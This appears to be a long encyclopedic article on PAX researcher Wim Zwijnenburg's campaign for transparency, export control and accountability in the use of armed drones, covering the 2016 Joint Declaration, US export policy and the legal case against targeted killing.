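# Wim Zwijnenburg's campaign for transparency and accountability in the use of armed drones

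## Armed drones, PAX and the start of a European campaign, to 2016

An armed drone, or armed unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) in official texts, is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. The United States sent armed drones into combat in Afghanistan in 2001. Ten years later, in *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* (2011), Oudes and Zwijnenburg could identify only the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom as users. Peace and human rights groups in Europe have since pressed governments to publish their rules for using armed drones, account for the people they kill with them and control exports. Wim Zwijnenburg, of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, has worked on that campaign from its early years.

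Zwijnenburg is PAX's project leader for humanitarian disarmament, the part of arms control that starts from the harm weapons do to people. *Wim Zwijnenburg*, a short biography on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, also describes him as a long-time contributor to Bellingcat, a collective that investigates conflicts using public material such as videos and satellite images. He has done field research in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, and has published on how those wars affected public health and the environment. According to PAX's *Armed drones* page, the organisation began its own open-source documentation of drones in 2012. From 2015 to 2021 Zwijnenburg coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones (EFAD), a network of civil society groups, on PAX's behalf. Few of the early texts are his alone. He wrote the 2011 report with his colleague Cor Oudes, PAX published later papers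 under its own name, and the 2016 Call to Action was a joint text by the whole coalition.

### How a strike works, and why drones might make force easier

In a speech published by the Dutch institute Clingendael, Homan (2011) described the American Predator as an aircraft that can stay in the air for 24 hours and fire Hellfire missiles while its pilots sit at a base in Nevada. Oudes and Zwijnenburg wrote that a typical crew consisted of a pilot, a weapons expert and a sensor analyst. Militaries used these crews to fire in support of troops on the ground, to kill specific people, and to watch an area continuously so that they could attack at once if something suspicious appeared.

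Preparation for a strike consists mostly of surveillance. The aircraft circles for hours and sends back live video, which analysts compare with other intelligence, such as intercepted phone signals, to identify the people below. The crew can mark a target with a laser, but in the systems that Oudes and Zwijnenburg described, a person still decided whether to fire. Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held the operator responsible for ensuring that the commander's decision rested on visual confirmation. Practice above that level varies. In Pakistan, the CIA, a civilian agency, ran the strikes. According to *Armed Drones in Europe* (2019), by Cvijic, Klingenberg and colleagues, Germany's defence minister told parliament in 2014 that the armed forces could deploy drones only with parliamentary consent, after which soldiers would decide within fixed rules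 of engagement.

Analysts can misinterpret drone images even after long observation. In Afghanistan in 2010, US helicopters fired on several cars after analysts, relying partly on drone images, mistook civilians, including women and children, for Taliban fighters. According to a later analysis, the mistake was caused by an excess of information. Oudes and Zwijnenburg concluded that drone images help only when other sources provide context and enough people are available to interpret them.

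PAX has argued in nearly everything it has written on drones that they make it easier to use force. A government that sends pilots or soldiers risks their deaths, and voters may punish it for those deaths. Drones remove that restraint because they carry no crew, and they weaken the financial restraint because they are cheaper. Their long flight times also keep weapons over the same area day after day, so an attack needs no separate decision to send a mission. Oudes and Zwijnenburg could cite the US Senate, which in 2000 set a goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 because it believed the public would tolerate fewer and fewer military casualties.

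Their figures for Pakistan fit the argument: nine drone strikes from 2004 to 2007, and 53 in 2010 alone. But the US drone fleet more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, and nobody can observe how many raids Washington would have ordered without drones. Militaries also limited the risk to their pilots before they had armed drones. According to the same report, NATO forbade its pilots to fly below 15,000 feet over Kosovo. Better evidence comes from Marjan Lucas, who ran the organisation's Pakistan programme. She said that Pakistan would never have let crewed foreign aircraft into its airspace, yet tolerated drones as a necessary evil. If she was right, the absence of a pilot also made Pakistan more willing to allow strikes on its territory.

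Oudes and Zwijnenburg granted that endurance also counts in the drone's favour, because a crew that can wait can check who is near the target and hold fire. They worried that armies would use the added precision to attack riskier targets, as they thought had happened with laser-guided bombs, which commanders dropped where they would never have risked an unguided one. The casualty data available in 2011 could not settle the matter. One American think tank estimated that civilians made up a third of those killed in drone strikes in Pakistan, while a Pakistani count put the ratio at fifty civilians for every militant.

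No treaty deals specifically with the use of armed drones, as participants heard at PAX's *Informal Roundtable Meeting on Military Drones in Africa* (2023), so general law applies. International humanitarian law applies only in an armed conflict. It allows a party to kill enemy fighters even when they pose no immediate threat, if the party distinguishes them from civilians, takes precautions and keeps expected civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. International human rights law protects individuals against states at all times and allows lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat. A strike that would be lawful in an armed conflict may therefore be an unlawful killing outside one.

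### From the first report to the first resolutions

IKV Pax Christi, as PAX was then called, published *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* in 2011. Oudes and Zwijnenburg wrote of "negative feelings" about armed and autonomous robots and condemned extrajudicial killings as morally unacceptable, but they did not demand a ban. They asked for a debate in the Netherlands before the government decided whether to buy armed drones. They said that states already using them should disclose how they used them and how many civilians they killed, and should examine whether the aircraft really made people on the ground safer. They also wanted governments to test new weapons against ethical and legal principles before using them, to leave decisions in war to humans, and to agree quickly on a legal framework for drone killings centred on protecting civilians.

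Three years later, members of the European Parliament took up much of this. Five political groups, from the centre-right to the left, tabled the *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) on 25 February 2014. Parliament passed it two days later by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions, according to the summary of its *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014). Members called on EU governments to oppose and ban extrajudicial targeted killings, not to commit unlawful targeted killings or help others commit them, and to act when they reasonably suspected that someone within their jurisdiction was connected to one. They wanted armed drones included in arms control regimes, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and a common EU position on drone use. They also wanted other countries' drone strikes to be open to judicial review, with remedies for victims. Parliament asked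 the Commission for information on EU money in drone research and for human rights impact assessments of new projects.

The majority was huge, but EU member states control their own defence policy, and their governments were much less supportive, as a vote in Geneva showed a month later. On 28 March 2014 the UN Human Rights Council adopted *Ensuring use of remotely piloted aircraft or armed drones in counter-terrorism* (2014), which urged states to keep drone use within international law. It also called on them to be transparent in their records of that use and to hold prompt, independent and impartial investigations wherever there were signs of a violation. The vote was 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions. Of the nine EU members then on the Council, only Ireland voted in favour. France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in voting against, and the other six EU members abstained.

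In *Human Rights Council, Geneva* (2014), the UK government argued that existing law was sufficient and that the resolution wrongly treated drones as a special case, when they were precision weapons that could reduce civilian casualties. It also said the Council was the wrong place to discuss weapons systems and had no mandate over humanitarian law, which it considered the appropriate law for drones in armed conflict. Much of this is an objection to the forum. A government could accept all of these arguments and still owe the public an account of its strikes, but the British statement did not address that obligation.

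The UN Human Rights Council returned to the subject on 26 March 2015 with *Ensuring use of remotely piloted aircraft or armed drones in counter-terrorism* (2015). It welcomed an expert panel it had held the previous September and invited UN human rights bodies to keep watching for violations, but made no new demand of states. The resolution passed by 29 votes to 6, with the same six countries opposed. The Netherlands, by now a member of the Council, was among the 12 that abstained.

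### Dutch purchases and export controls

The Dutch government planned to buy four unarmed Reapers, larger successors to the Predator, and PAX expected it to arm them fairly soon. PAX's *Policy brief Bewapende Drones* (2014), written for members of parliament with Zwijnenburg as the contact, opposed buying armed drones, or drones that could later carry arms, unless the government met three conditions. Parliament had to have a right of consent. Information about a target had to be conclusive, with verification on the ground in addition to intercepted signals. Armed drones also had to have a defined role in a wider mission, so that civilians would not live under a permanent armed presence, as PAX said people did in Pakistan and Yemen.

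The brief also cited press reports that the United States had used Dutch intelligence for drone strikes in Somalia. PAX wanted the two Dutch intelligence services to stop sharing information with Washington as long as there was a risk it would be used for such strikes. This moved the debate from owning armed drones to helping countries that own them, a question that concerned far more European governments than the few that had armed drones themselves.

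The next report, PAX's *Unmanned & Uncontrolled*, which the organisation dates to 29 August 2015, covered drone exports. According to PAX's *Who controls the export of drones?*, more than 80 countries by then had some kind of drone in their arsenals, and Iran was supplying drones to Syria, Sudan and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. ISIS and Hamas were using civilian models for reconnaissance and to coordinate attacks. PAX concluded that existing controls were inadequate for both military and civilian drones. It called for stricter export controls on drone technology and a broad debate on the use of armed uncrewed systems inside and outside conflict areas.

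In February 2016, PAX and the consultancy Armament Research Services published a companion study, *Emerging Unmanned Threats*, on armed groups' use of shop-bought drones. In a statement published by PAX, Zwijnenburg said the study showed why people should take the lack of export controls on dual-use drone technology seriously. Commercial drones and their parts are dual-use because they have both civilian and military uses. That October, the Dutch government responded to *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* in a letter to parliament, *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)* (2016). The government welcomed PAX's part in the discussion and reported on a consultation with academics, companies and NGOs. They had found that plenty of export regulation already existed, but that it was struggling to keep up with the technology and the growing availability of small commercial drones. The government thus conceded PAX's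 main point about such drones, though it promised talks, not new rules.

### The European Forum on Armed Drones

EFAD brought these strands together in its Call to Action, a single set of demands that member groups adopted unanimously in Brussels on 7 April 2016. It was endorsed by 24 organisations, including Amnesty International, Reprieve, Airwars, Drone Wars UK and the International Commission of Jurists. The Open Society Foundations, which funded PAX's drone work, also endorsed it. According to Statewatch's *European use of military drones expanding*, the network presented the text at a Brussels meeting on the eve of a European Parliament session about drones and human rights in counter-terrorism. Two American drone whistleblowers, Cian Westmoreland and Lisa Ling, attended.

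The European Forum on Armed Drones addressed European governments, acting singly and through European institutions, with five groups of demands:

1. Articulate clear policies. Every state must publish its policy and legal position on armed drones, including on possible collaboration in other countries' operations. States that use armed drones must also publish their rules and procedures, and show how they prevent, mitigate and investigate unlawful deaths and all other civilian harm. A government with no drones would still have to commit itself to a legal view. The German government had avoided this in 2013, when it told parliament that it could not judge whether armed drone use had always been legitimate.

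2. Prevent complicity. States must not assist unlawful strikes, for example with logistics or with data for tracking targets, and European states must accept their responsibility as third parties. To comply, a government would have to find out what its allies do with its intelligence and with bases on its soil, set conditions, and withdraw help when an ally breaks them. For Germany and Italy that meant confronting Washington over the bases at Ramstein and Sigonella. Cvijic and colleagues found that by 2019 no Italian government had publicly addressed the legal implications of US strikes from Sigonella.

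3. Ensure transparency. All states should share and publish information that helps to build restrictive norms, prevent harm and strengthen international law. States that use armed drones for counter-terrorism must explain in public, case by case and in good time, the legal and factual grounds for targeting a person or group, and give the number and identities of the casualties. A defence ministry would have to release material it normally keeps secret. It would also need casualty recording, the systematic documentation of who was killed or injured, where, when and how, in places where it may have nobody on the ground.

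4. Establish accountability. States involved in strikes must investigate every allegation of unlawful death or civilian harm promptly, thoroughly, independently and impartially, and publish the results. All states must uphold victims' rights, with effective access to courts and to reparation. The Human Rights Council had asked for investigations only where there were signs of a breach of international law. EFAD's version also takes in harm from strikes that may have been lawful, so a government would need investigators outside the chain of command, and courts that hear claims from foreigners abroad.

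5. Control proliferation. All states must tighten controls on transfers of military and dual-use drone technology, use the same categories of drone across national, regional and international rules, and apply clear criteria to stop irresponsible transfers. They should also join a global debate on stricter control. A government would have to rewrite its licensing rules and negotiate common definitions with other exporters. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms transfers, has entries for uncrewed aircraft, but UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* page quotes definitions that cover only those designed, equipped or modified to fire or drop weapons. A commercial quadcopter leaves the shop as none of these.

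The text does not call for any government to give up armed drones. It says states "must" investigate and license, but only "should" take part in the global debate. Governments had already begun that debate on exports, and the Netherlands hosted one of the first meetings of the small group behind the Joint Declaration, the US-led political statement of October 2016.

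## The 2016 Joint Declaration on drone exports and PAX's criticism of it

According to JD Supra's *Armed Drone Export Control Update*, American diplomats circulated a confidential draft of the Joint Declaration in August 2016 at a Geneva conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, the binding agreement on exports of conventional weapons. The State Department published the final version on 5 October. The one-page declaration contains five principles for the export and later use of armed or "strike-enabled" drones. Strike-enabled drones carry equipment made only for delivering weapons.

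### The five principles

*Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, contains the full text of the Joint Declaration. Signatories "recognize" the principles but do not undertake to follow them. The word "must" appears only once, in the preamble, and applies to "the international community" as a whole. The preamble also protects every state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or buying armed drones.

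Under principle A, signatories accept that international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law "as applicable", applies to armed drones as it does to other weapons. Both bodies of law already bound the signatories, so the principle adds no new duty. The phrase "as applicable" leaves each government to decide which body of law governs a strike, and outside a war that choice can determine whether the killing was lawful. State Department spokesman Mark Toner said the Declaration reflected a growing consensus that international law covers drones, according to AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016). But even the British government, which had voted against the UN resolutions on drones, already accepted this.

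Principle B covers responsible export in line with "existing relevant international arms control and disarmament norms", but does not name any, so a signatory could satisfy it with whatever norms it had already accepted. The Arms Trade Treaty would have been an obvious one to name, but the United States had not ratified it.

Principle C is the closest the declaration comes to a test for approving exports. Exports should be consistent with the principles of existing export control regimes, and the exporter should consider the buyer's record of meeting its international obligations. An exporter that finds a bad record may still approve the sale. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, however, must assess the consequences of a transfer and refuse it if it would contribute to violations of humanitarian or human rights law.

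Principle D addresses openness about exports through "appropriate voluntary transparency measures", such as reports to existing mechanisms, "where appropriate" and with due regard to national security. One such mechanism is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, whose reporting record UNIDIR rated as very poor. A government could report nothing and still comply with the principle. The principle covers only sales, so it does not require a state to disclose whom it has killed with its drones.

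The declaration's firmest commitment is principle E, in which signatories resolve to keep discussing how all states can transfer and use drones responsibly.

Jensen (2016) reported in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* that the United States and 44 other countries backed the text on 5 October, and that 48 had signed by late that month. By August 2017, 53 states had endorsed it, including the United States. Cvijic and colleagues noted that every EU member had joined except France, Croatia and Cyprus. China, Israel, Russia and France had not joined when the State Department issued the text, according to The Express Tribune's *US, other countries issue declaration on export, use of armed drones*. UNIDIR cited a count of nine countries that had used armed drones in combat. Of these, only the United States, the United Kingdom, Iraq and Nigeria signed.

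### PAX's brief and the joint statement

PAX's September 2017 policy brief, *Global Ambitions for Armed Drones*, lists Zwijnenburg as the contact, not as an author, so its views are PAX's. PAX objected that the US government had shown other governments a fixed text and left out civil society. It also objected to the content, in which it found loopholes, voluntary commitments and no way to hold current drone users to account.

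The Declaration's text supports the second complaint. The complaint about process is harder to judge. Brian Nilsson, the State Department official responsible for defence trade controls, said that close allies had been sceptical at first and had urged the department to start with principles and settle the details later. His account, in Defense News' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration*, suggests that some governments influenced the procedure, if not the wording. UNIDIR found that other states thought a like-minded group had negotiated the Declaration in advance. Zwijnenburg was one of the UNIDIR study's peer reviewers, so it was not wholly independent of the campaign, but UNIDIR had also held four symposiums with officials and experts, and American officials had briefed the participants.

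PAX made five recommendations, including monitoring, an exchange of information on denied export licences and an annual review. The exchange would address a familiar problem in the arms trade, where one exporter refuses a sale on human rights grounds and another makes it without knowing about the refusal. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal export control group of 42 states, already tell each other when they refuse to sell sensitive dual-use goods. PAX was asking a slightly larger group to adopt a practice that many of its members already knew.

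The same month, 19 organisations issued a joint statement. The signatories listed by Drone Wars (2017) include PAX, Amnesty International, the disarmament group Article 36 and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic. Article 36's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative* lists a twentieth signatory, the Pennsylvania Council of Churches. By then a small US-led group of states was drafting more detailed standards. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reported that the group was believed to be consulting other governments alongside that year's Arms Trade Treaty conference.

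The coalition wanted the drafting opened to all countries, with meaningful consultation of experts, industry and affected communities. On exports, it asked for:

- a robust, independent assessment of human rights in the importing state;
- standards in line with the Arms Trade Treaty;
- strong implementation and verification;
- an exchange of information between signatories on how they used drones;
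- an annual review to keep the list of controlled items up to date with the technology.

It also asked for casualty recording and judicial review, and wanted states to agree on what "responsible use" meant.

The groups mainly feared that governments would set standards below what the law already required. A political text cannot repeal a treaty, but a government accused of an unlawful sale could point to its compliance with the weaker text. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington policy research group, made this argument to Defense News, saying low standards gave governments "a blank check". The danger is plausible, but the coalition did not cite a government that had used the Declaration this way, and the text was less than a year old.

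### If a buyer misuses its drones

Suppose a government with a mixed human rights record buys six armed drones from a signatory. A year later, the government bombs a town that supports the opposition and kills civilians.

Under the Declaration, the exporter should have considered the buyer's record before the sale, but could still have approved it. The exporter might have reported the transfer to the UN Register. The bombing broke laws that already bound the buyer, but the Declaration does not require anyone to investigate, publish findings or stop deliveries of missiles and spare parts. Other signatories can raise the matter at their next meeting. If the buyer asks for more drones, the exporter should take the bombing into account. If the exporter refuses, the buyer can go to another signatory, which may never learn of the refusal.

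With PAX's additions, monitoring would produce a record of the bombing independent of the buyer's account. The exporter would have to explain the sale to other governments at the annual review, and the second signatory would know about the refusal before it decided. These measures would make it harder for governments in the agreement to claim ignorance, but they would not punish the buyer or compensate the town, and a supplier outside the agreement could still supply the buyer.

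Under a policy of February 2015, the United States already required buyers of its military drones to agree to use them in accordance with international law, a promise the Declaration does not contain. DSCA's *Note on Principles of Use of Military Unmanned Aerial Systems*, an instruction from the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales to foreign governments, added a note on this to the sale documents. In the example, a buyer of American drones would have broken a promise to the United States as well as the law.

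### How the criticism stands up to the replies

At the State Department, Toner called the text an "important first step" towards comprehensive standards, and Nilsson said that countries that signed could take part when talks on the details began in 2017. Nilsson acknowledged that several governments had said the text lowered standards. He answered that it set a bar for working towards standards, and that many of those governments had later joined.

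Nilsson's model was the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles, which also began with a small number of countries agreeing on principles. By 2017 it had 138 subscribing states, which shows that such an agreement can grow. Subscribers to the Code make annual declarations and give notice before they launch missiles, yet UNIDIR still recorded poor compliance and doubts about the Code's legitimacy. The drone Declaration had no comparable measures, so Nilsson's defence of it depended on the next round of talks.

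Those talks produced little. For some time it was unclear whether the Trump administration would continue them. Zwijnenburg and Postma reported in *Unmanned Ambitions* (August 2018) that the initiative had made no progress. In November 2019, three years after the Declaration, Cvijic and colleagues described a core group of Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States that was still working on standards. Civil society had still not been consulted or told how the work was going, which strengthened PAX's complaint about the process.

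Stohl considered the effort "desirable and needed", but she came close to rejecting the text outright, writing before its release that "sometimes doing nothing is better than doing something". She objected partly because the declaration set lower standards than American law, so American companies would have to meet stricter rules than their competitors. This argument supports raising other countries' standards, as PAX wanted, but a government could just as easily use it to justify lowering its own.

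Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist then at Columbia University, pointed out on the legal site Lawfare that a buyer refused by a signatory could go to China or Israel (*New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, 2016). Jordan had reportedly looked for Chinese drones after growing impatient with American refusals. Lin-Greenberg feared that Washington would lose influence over how such countries used their drones. He also feared that critics of arms sales would hold up sales to allies by citing the buyer's record, which exporters are meant to consider under principle C. His argument is harder for PAX to answer because stricter rules for signatories alone could make these problems worse.

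In worrying about exports, he overestimated the Declaration's influence. Signatories could approve any sale, and the real obstacle was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of 35 states founded in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its members treat a drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres much like a missile, and start from a "strong presumption of denial" when considering its export. As a result, the United States had approved armed drone exports only to Britain, Italy and France, according to *A new U.S. policy makes it (somewhat) easier to export drones* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS.

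Zwijnenburg's point about absent suppliers is valid, but he did not see their absence as a reason to give up on standards. He called the Declaration a large step in the right direction and wanted more rigorous rules that all the major exporters accepted. PAX and its partners also wanted every country involved. But China and Israel had little reason to accept the strict terms PAX proposed, and a text they would accept might be as weak as the Declaration.

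To get around part of this problem, UNIDIR suggested that a group of states propose a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security. The resolution would ask for an open working group on both the transfer and the use of drones. Such groups can usually decide by majority, so no single exporter could block a decision, though it could still ignore the outcome. By November 2019 no state had proposed the resolution.

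### American export rules since 2018

The Trump administration, meanwhile, loosened its own controls. On 19 April 2018 the president signed a memorandum replacing the 2015 policy, which the White House called "overly restrictive", according to Defense One's *Trump revises rules for export of military drones* (2018). FlightGlobal reported that American companies could now sell armed drones directly to allies and partners rather than through the government's sales system. World Politics Review's *Separating Fact From Hype in Trump's New Policy on Drone Exports* noted that the policy listed trade opportunities for American companies first among its five objectives. The full policy was classified, as the Obama administration's had been.

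PAX denounced the change in an unsigned statement, saying the administration appeared to be "putting profit above human rights" and that more countries might now misuse drones as the United States had. EFAD issued a coalition statement that called on states to agree on clear standards for the lawful use and transfer of armed drones, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *EFAD Statement*, a summary in a database on reparations for war victims. EFAD also used the American decision to press European governments on their own conduct, repeating its 2016 demand that states not assist unlawful strikes and specifying this time that a reasonably foreseeable risk of a violation was enough to rule out assistance.

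The US government had also issued a new general policy on arms transfers that week. The Stimson Center criticised it for looking mainly at future risk, which allowed officials to overlook a buyer's past conduct if the buyer promised to try harder not to cause harm intentionally. If that reading is right, the United States was moving away from principle C, which it had written itself, within 18 months of the Joint Declaration.

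The next change came in 2020, after more than two years of talks in which MTCR members had not agreed to relax the rules for drones. The White House announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat large drones that cannot fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour as part of the regime's less restricted category, so the presumption of denial would no longer stop their export. The propeller-driven Reaper flies well below that speed. The White House maintained that the change was consistent with MTCR guidelines and that each sale would still be rigorously reviewed. A signatory of the Declaration could therefore reinterpret an export control regime on its own and still claim to respect its principles.

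The United States was still trying to ease exports in the summer of 2026. On 18 August the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported White House plans to simplify arms export controls for allies and partners (*США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями*, 2026). Later that month the German defence site CPM Defence Network reported that Washington wanted to boost drone exports in particular (*Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken*, 2026).

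### New producers and commercial drones

*Unmanned Ambitions*, which Zwijnenburg wrote with his colleague Foeke Postma, turned from the established exporters to the countries behind them. It identified 21 states, led by Iran and Turkey, that made more than 60 types of mid-range and low-end military drone. Most of these aircraft used radio links instead of satellites, which made them cheaper and easier to operate. Zwijnenburg and Postma asked who would build "the AK-47 version of the drone", one that almost any army or armed group could afford and use.

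They drew on media reports, trade fairs and manufacturers' own material, and warned that companies also exhibit aircraft that may never enter service. The figure of 60 may therefore include some of these, although the list was also, by their own account, far from exhaustive. Their wider point holds whatever the exact number. Many of the new producers were outside the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Arms Trade Treaty, so an agreement among the old suppliers would cover a shrinking share of the trade.

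Zwijnenburg and Postma made five recommendations on behalf of PAX. They wanted a group of experts, diplomats and civil society organisations to survey the risks of all types of drone, including civilian ones. They asked states to widen their control lists and assess how a buyer might misuse drones in its region. They also wanted states to set up a "normative and/or regulatory framework" for drone use and exports, wording that left open whether PAX was asking for binding rules. Finally, they asked states to hold inclusive multilateral talks and raise drone use and exports in the UN General Assembly.

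Commercial drones were the hardest to control. ISIS had fitted shop-bought models with small home-made munitions, and Iraqi forces then did the same with 40-millimetre grenades. An ordinary quadcopter and its camera do not count as strike-enabled under the Declaration, because neither is made only for delivering weapons. The Wassenaar lists cover some dual-use drones and parts, but many components are not obviously military. As Zwijnenburg and Postma wrote, the same infrared camera can track a fighter or find damaged soil, and anyone can download free autopilot software.

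They did not say which parts states should add to their lists or what the threshold should be. If it is too high, armed groups can keep buying what they need, but if it is too low, licensing officers have to examine sales to farmers, film crews and hobbyists. PAX asked for a broader discussion of these limits, which was reasonable in 2018 but gave governments little to put into a regulation.

The two markets have since become harder to tell apart. In 2018 Zwijnenburg and Postma pointed to the R1, a "self-flying camera" from the American company Skydio that used artificial intelligence to follow and film its owner, and predicted that armed forces would soon adopt the technology. CPM Defence Network illustrated its August 2026 article on American drone exports with a picture of a Skydio reconnaissance drone.

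## The argument against targeted killing, 2018 to 2026

Two months after *Unmanned Ambitions*, PAX published *Human Rights and Human Realities* (Dvaladze, Jansen and Zwijnenburg, 2018), a report on what governments may lawfully do with armed drones once they own them. It examines targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a person it has selected in advance and does not have in custody. The report combines legal analysis with accounts from witnesses and bereaved relatives. PAX commissioned George Dvaladze, a doctoral candidate at the University of Geneva, to supply the legal content, so the argument is at least as much his as Zwijnenburg's. Reprieve, a British legal charity that supports victims of drone strikes, provided material for the case studies.

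### The legal argument

Dvaladze and two colleagues began by conceding that using armed drones is not in itself illegal. A state that fires a missile into another country needs a justification for using force there at all, usually self-defence under the UN Charter. Whether it may kill a particular person is a separate question. They thought governments confused the two when they cited self-defence against an "imminent threat" to justify killing an individual. A state acting in self-defence still has to obey the rules on how it uses force.

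Those rules depend on whether there is an armed conflict, which is a question of fact that a government cannot settle by announcing that it is at war. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a strike only as a last resort against an imminent threat. The authors wrote that targeting people solely because they belong to a group "hardly meets the requirement of imminent threat".

Human rights law also has no category of enemy fighter and, on their reading, makes no allowance for incidental deaths. A state may use lethal force only against the person who poses the threat, so a bystander's death is always "arbitrary", the legal term for a killing that violates the right to life. Courts have been less strict. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to pump gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hostages, although many hostages died. It did find that Russia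 had violated the right to life by planning the rescue poorly.

The argument works only if human rights law binds a state outside its own borders. Human rights bodies ask whether the victim was within the state's jurisdiction, and a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, had suggested that control from the air could be enough to establish this. The authors acknowledged a "heated debate" on this point. The United States has long denied that the main human rights treaty it has joined applies to its conduct abroad.

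The US government answered that its conflict with al-Qaeda followed the group's members wherever they went. On this "global battlefield", the more permissive law of war, also called humanitarian law, would apply, and an attacker could weigh the deaths of villagers in a country at peace against the military value of killing one al-Qaeda member there. Dvaladze and colleagues replied that humanitarian law does not govern strikes outside the states where the conflict is taking place. They thought that even inside those states, human rights standards might prevail away from the fighting. They conceded that the treaties set no specific geographical limit, so their firm conclusion relies on commentary, including a 2015 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

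### The killing of Mamana Bibi

In October 2012 a missile killed Mamana Bibi, a 67-year-old grandmother, as she gathered vegetables in her family's fields in the Pakistani village of Ghundi Kala. According to Dvaladze and colleagues, all nine of her grandchildren suffered life-altering injuries. Early reports described a strike on five militants, a weapons depot and a vehicle carrying foreign fighters. Investigators from Amnesty International, Reprieve and the BBC's *Panorama* went to the area and found that she was the only person killed. Her grandson Zubair, aged 13, later said he had come to fear blue skies because the drones did not fly when the sky was grey.

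The United States would not acknowledge the strike, so nobody outside the government could know which body of law it thought it was applying. The paper argued that the choice of law made no difference. If the United States was not a party to an armed conflict in Pakistan, human rights law applied. Mamana Bibi threatened nobody, and her death was arbitrary even if the crew was aiming at someone dangerous nearby.

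If there was an armed conflict, the crew could lawfully fire only at a military target. The investigators found no sign of one, so the authors considered the attack indiscriminate. At the very least, they wrote, the United States had not taken all feasible precautions, because it had failed to verify its target.

The human rights argument is stronger than the humanitarian law argument. If a court accepts that human rights law applied abroad, it need only find that an old woman picking vegetables posed no threat. The humanitarian law argument depends on what the crew saw and could have checked. Humanitarian law requires feasible precautions but can excuse a reasonable mistake, so the outcome is evidence of careless verification but not proof. The paper also pointed out that Washington had not denied that she was hit by accident, but silence about a strike is not an admission. If a militant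 was nearby, the lawfulness of the strike would depend on proportionality, which, according to the paper, was virtually impossible to judge with so little information.

### The case for the strikes

The American case starts from the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and in 2006 the US Supreme Court treated the fight with al-Qaeda as an armed conflict under the Geneva Conventions. If that is right, anyone who belongs to al-Qaeda's fighting forces is a lawful target. If the war had to stop at the Afghan border, al-Qaeda's fighters could have escaped attack by walking into Pakistan, where the authorities often could not or would not arrest them. American officials also argued that a group plotting in secret gives no warning, so a government that waits for a specific attack to begin will usually be too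 late.

This is persuasive for fighters who crossed from Pakistan to attack American troops and then returned. It is much weaker for people with loose ties to an affiliated group in Yemen or Somalia. The argument about imminence is also too broad. If a member of al-Qaeda is an imminent threat for as long as he remains a member, membership replaces imminence as the test, a substitution that Dvaladze and colleagues rejected.

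Defenders of drones also say that they kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. The paper answered that a missile can precisely hit the person the crew chose even when the crew chose the wrong person. It cited the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had counted at least 4,737 American drone strikes since 2004, with up to 10,667 people killed, of whom up to 1,551 were civilians. At the top of both ranges, civilians made up about 15 per cent of the dead. These figures do not show whether jets, artillery or ground raids would have killed more civilians, as the defenders claim. Even if precision helps an attacker spare bystanders, it does not make a strike lawful when the target poses no imminent threat.

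Some legal scholars would accept targeted killing under quasi-judicial safeguards. Reviewers independent of the operators would test the evidence before anyone approved a strike, officials would have to show that they could not capture the person, and an inquiry would follow the strike. Israel's Supreme Court set similar conditions in 2006, when it declined to rule that targeted killing was always lawful or always unlawful. In an armed conflict, such safeguards give the target more protection than the law of war strictly requires, but outside one they do not answer the objection to killing someone who is not about to attack. A panel can establish that a man belongs to al-Qaeda, but if he poses no imminent threat, killing him on its finding comes close to carrying out a death sentence passed in his absence.

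Even if Washington published everything it knew, lawyers would still disagree about how far an armed conflict extends, what "imminent" means and whether human rights treaties bind a state when it acts abroad. Other disagreements are about facts, and the government that carried out the strike holds most of the evidence on them: whether the violence was organised and intense enough to count as an armed conflict, who the target was, whether anyone could have arrested him, and who was nearby.

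### Zwijnenburg's demands for the Dutch Reapers

On 3 January 2020 an American Reaper drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Soleimani was a serving officer of a state, so the claim of a conflict with al-Qaeda did not cover him. A week after the strike, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* carried an opinion piece by Zwijnenburg, which appeared in English as PAX's *Think before you act*. The argument is his own, but he made its main demand in PAX's name. He cited the strike, together with an Emirati drone attack that killed dozens of recruits in Libya the same weekend, as a sign that drones were making violence easier, but he did not examine whether killing Soleimani was legal.

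Zwijnenburg accepted that the law of war was clear enough for regular wars, but he was concerned about counter-terrorism elsewhere. He wrote that the United States, Israel, Britain and France were prepared to use drones for attacks outside regular conflicts that they would not have carried out by other means, and that none of them would say what the limits were. He gave no evidence for the claim about other means, which is harder to check than the claim about limits. He warned that dozens of other countries with military drones were likely to follow the American example.

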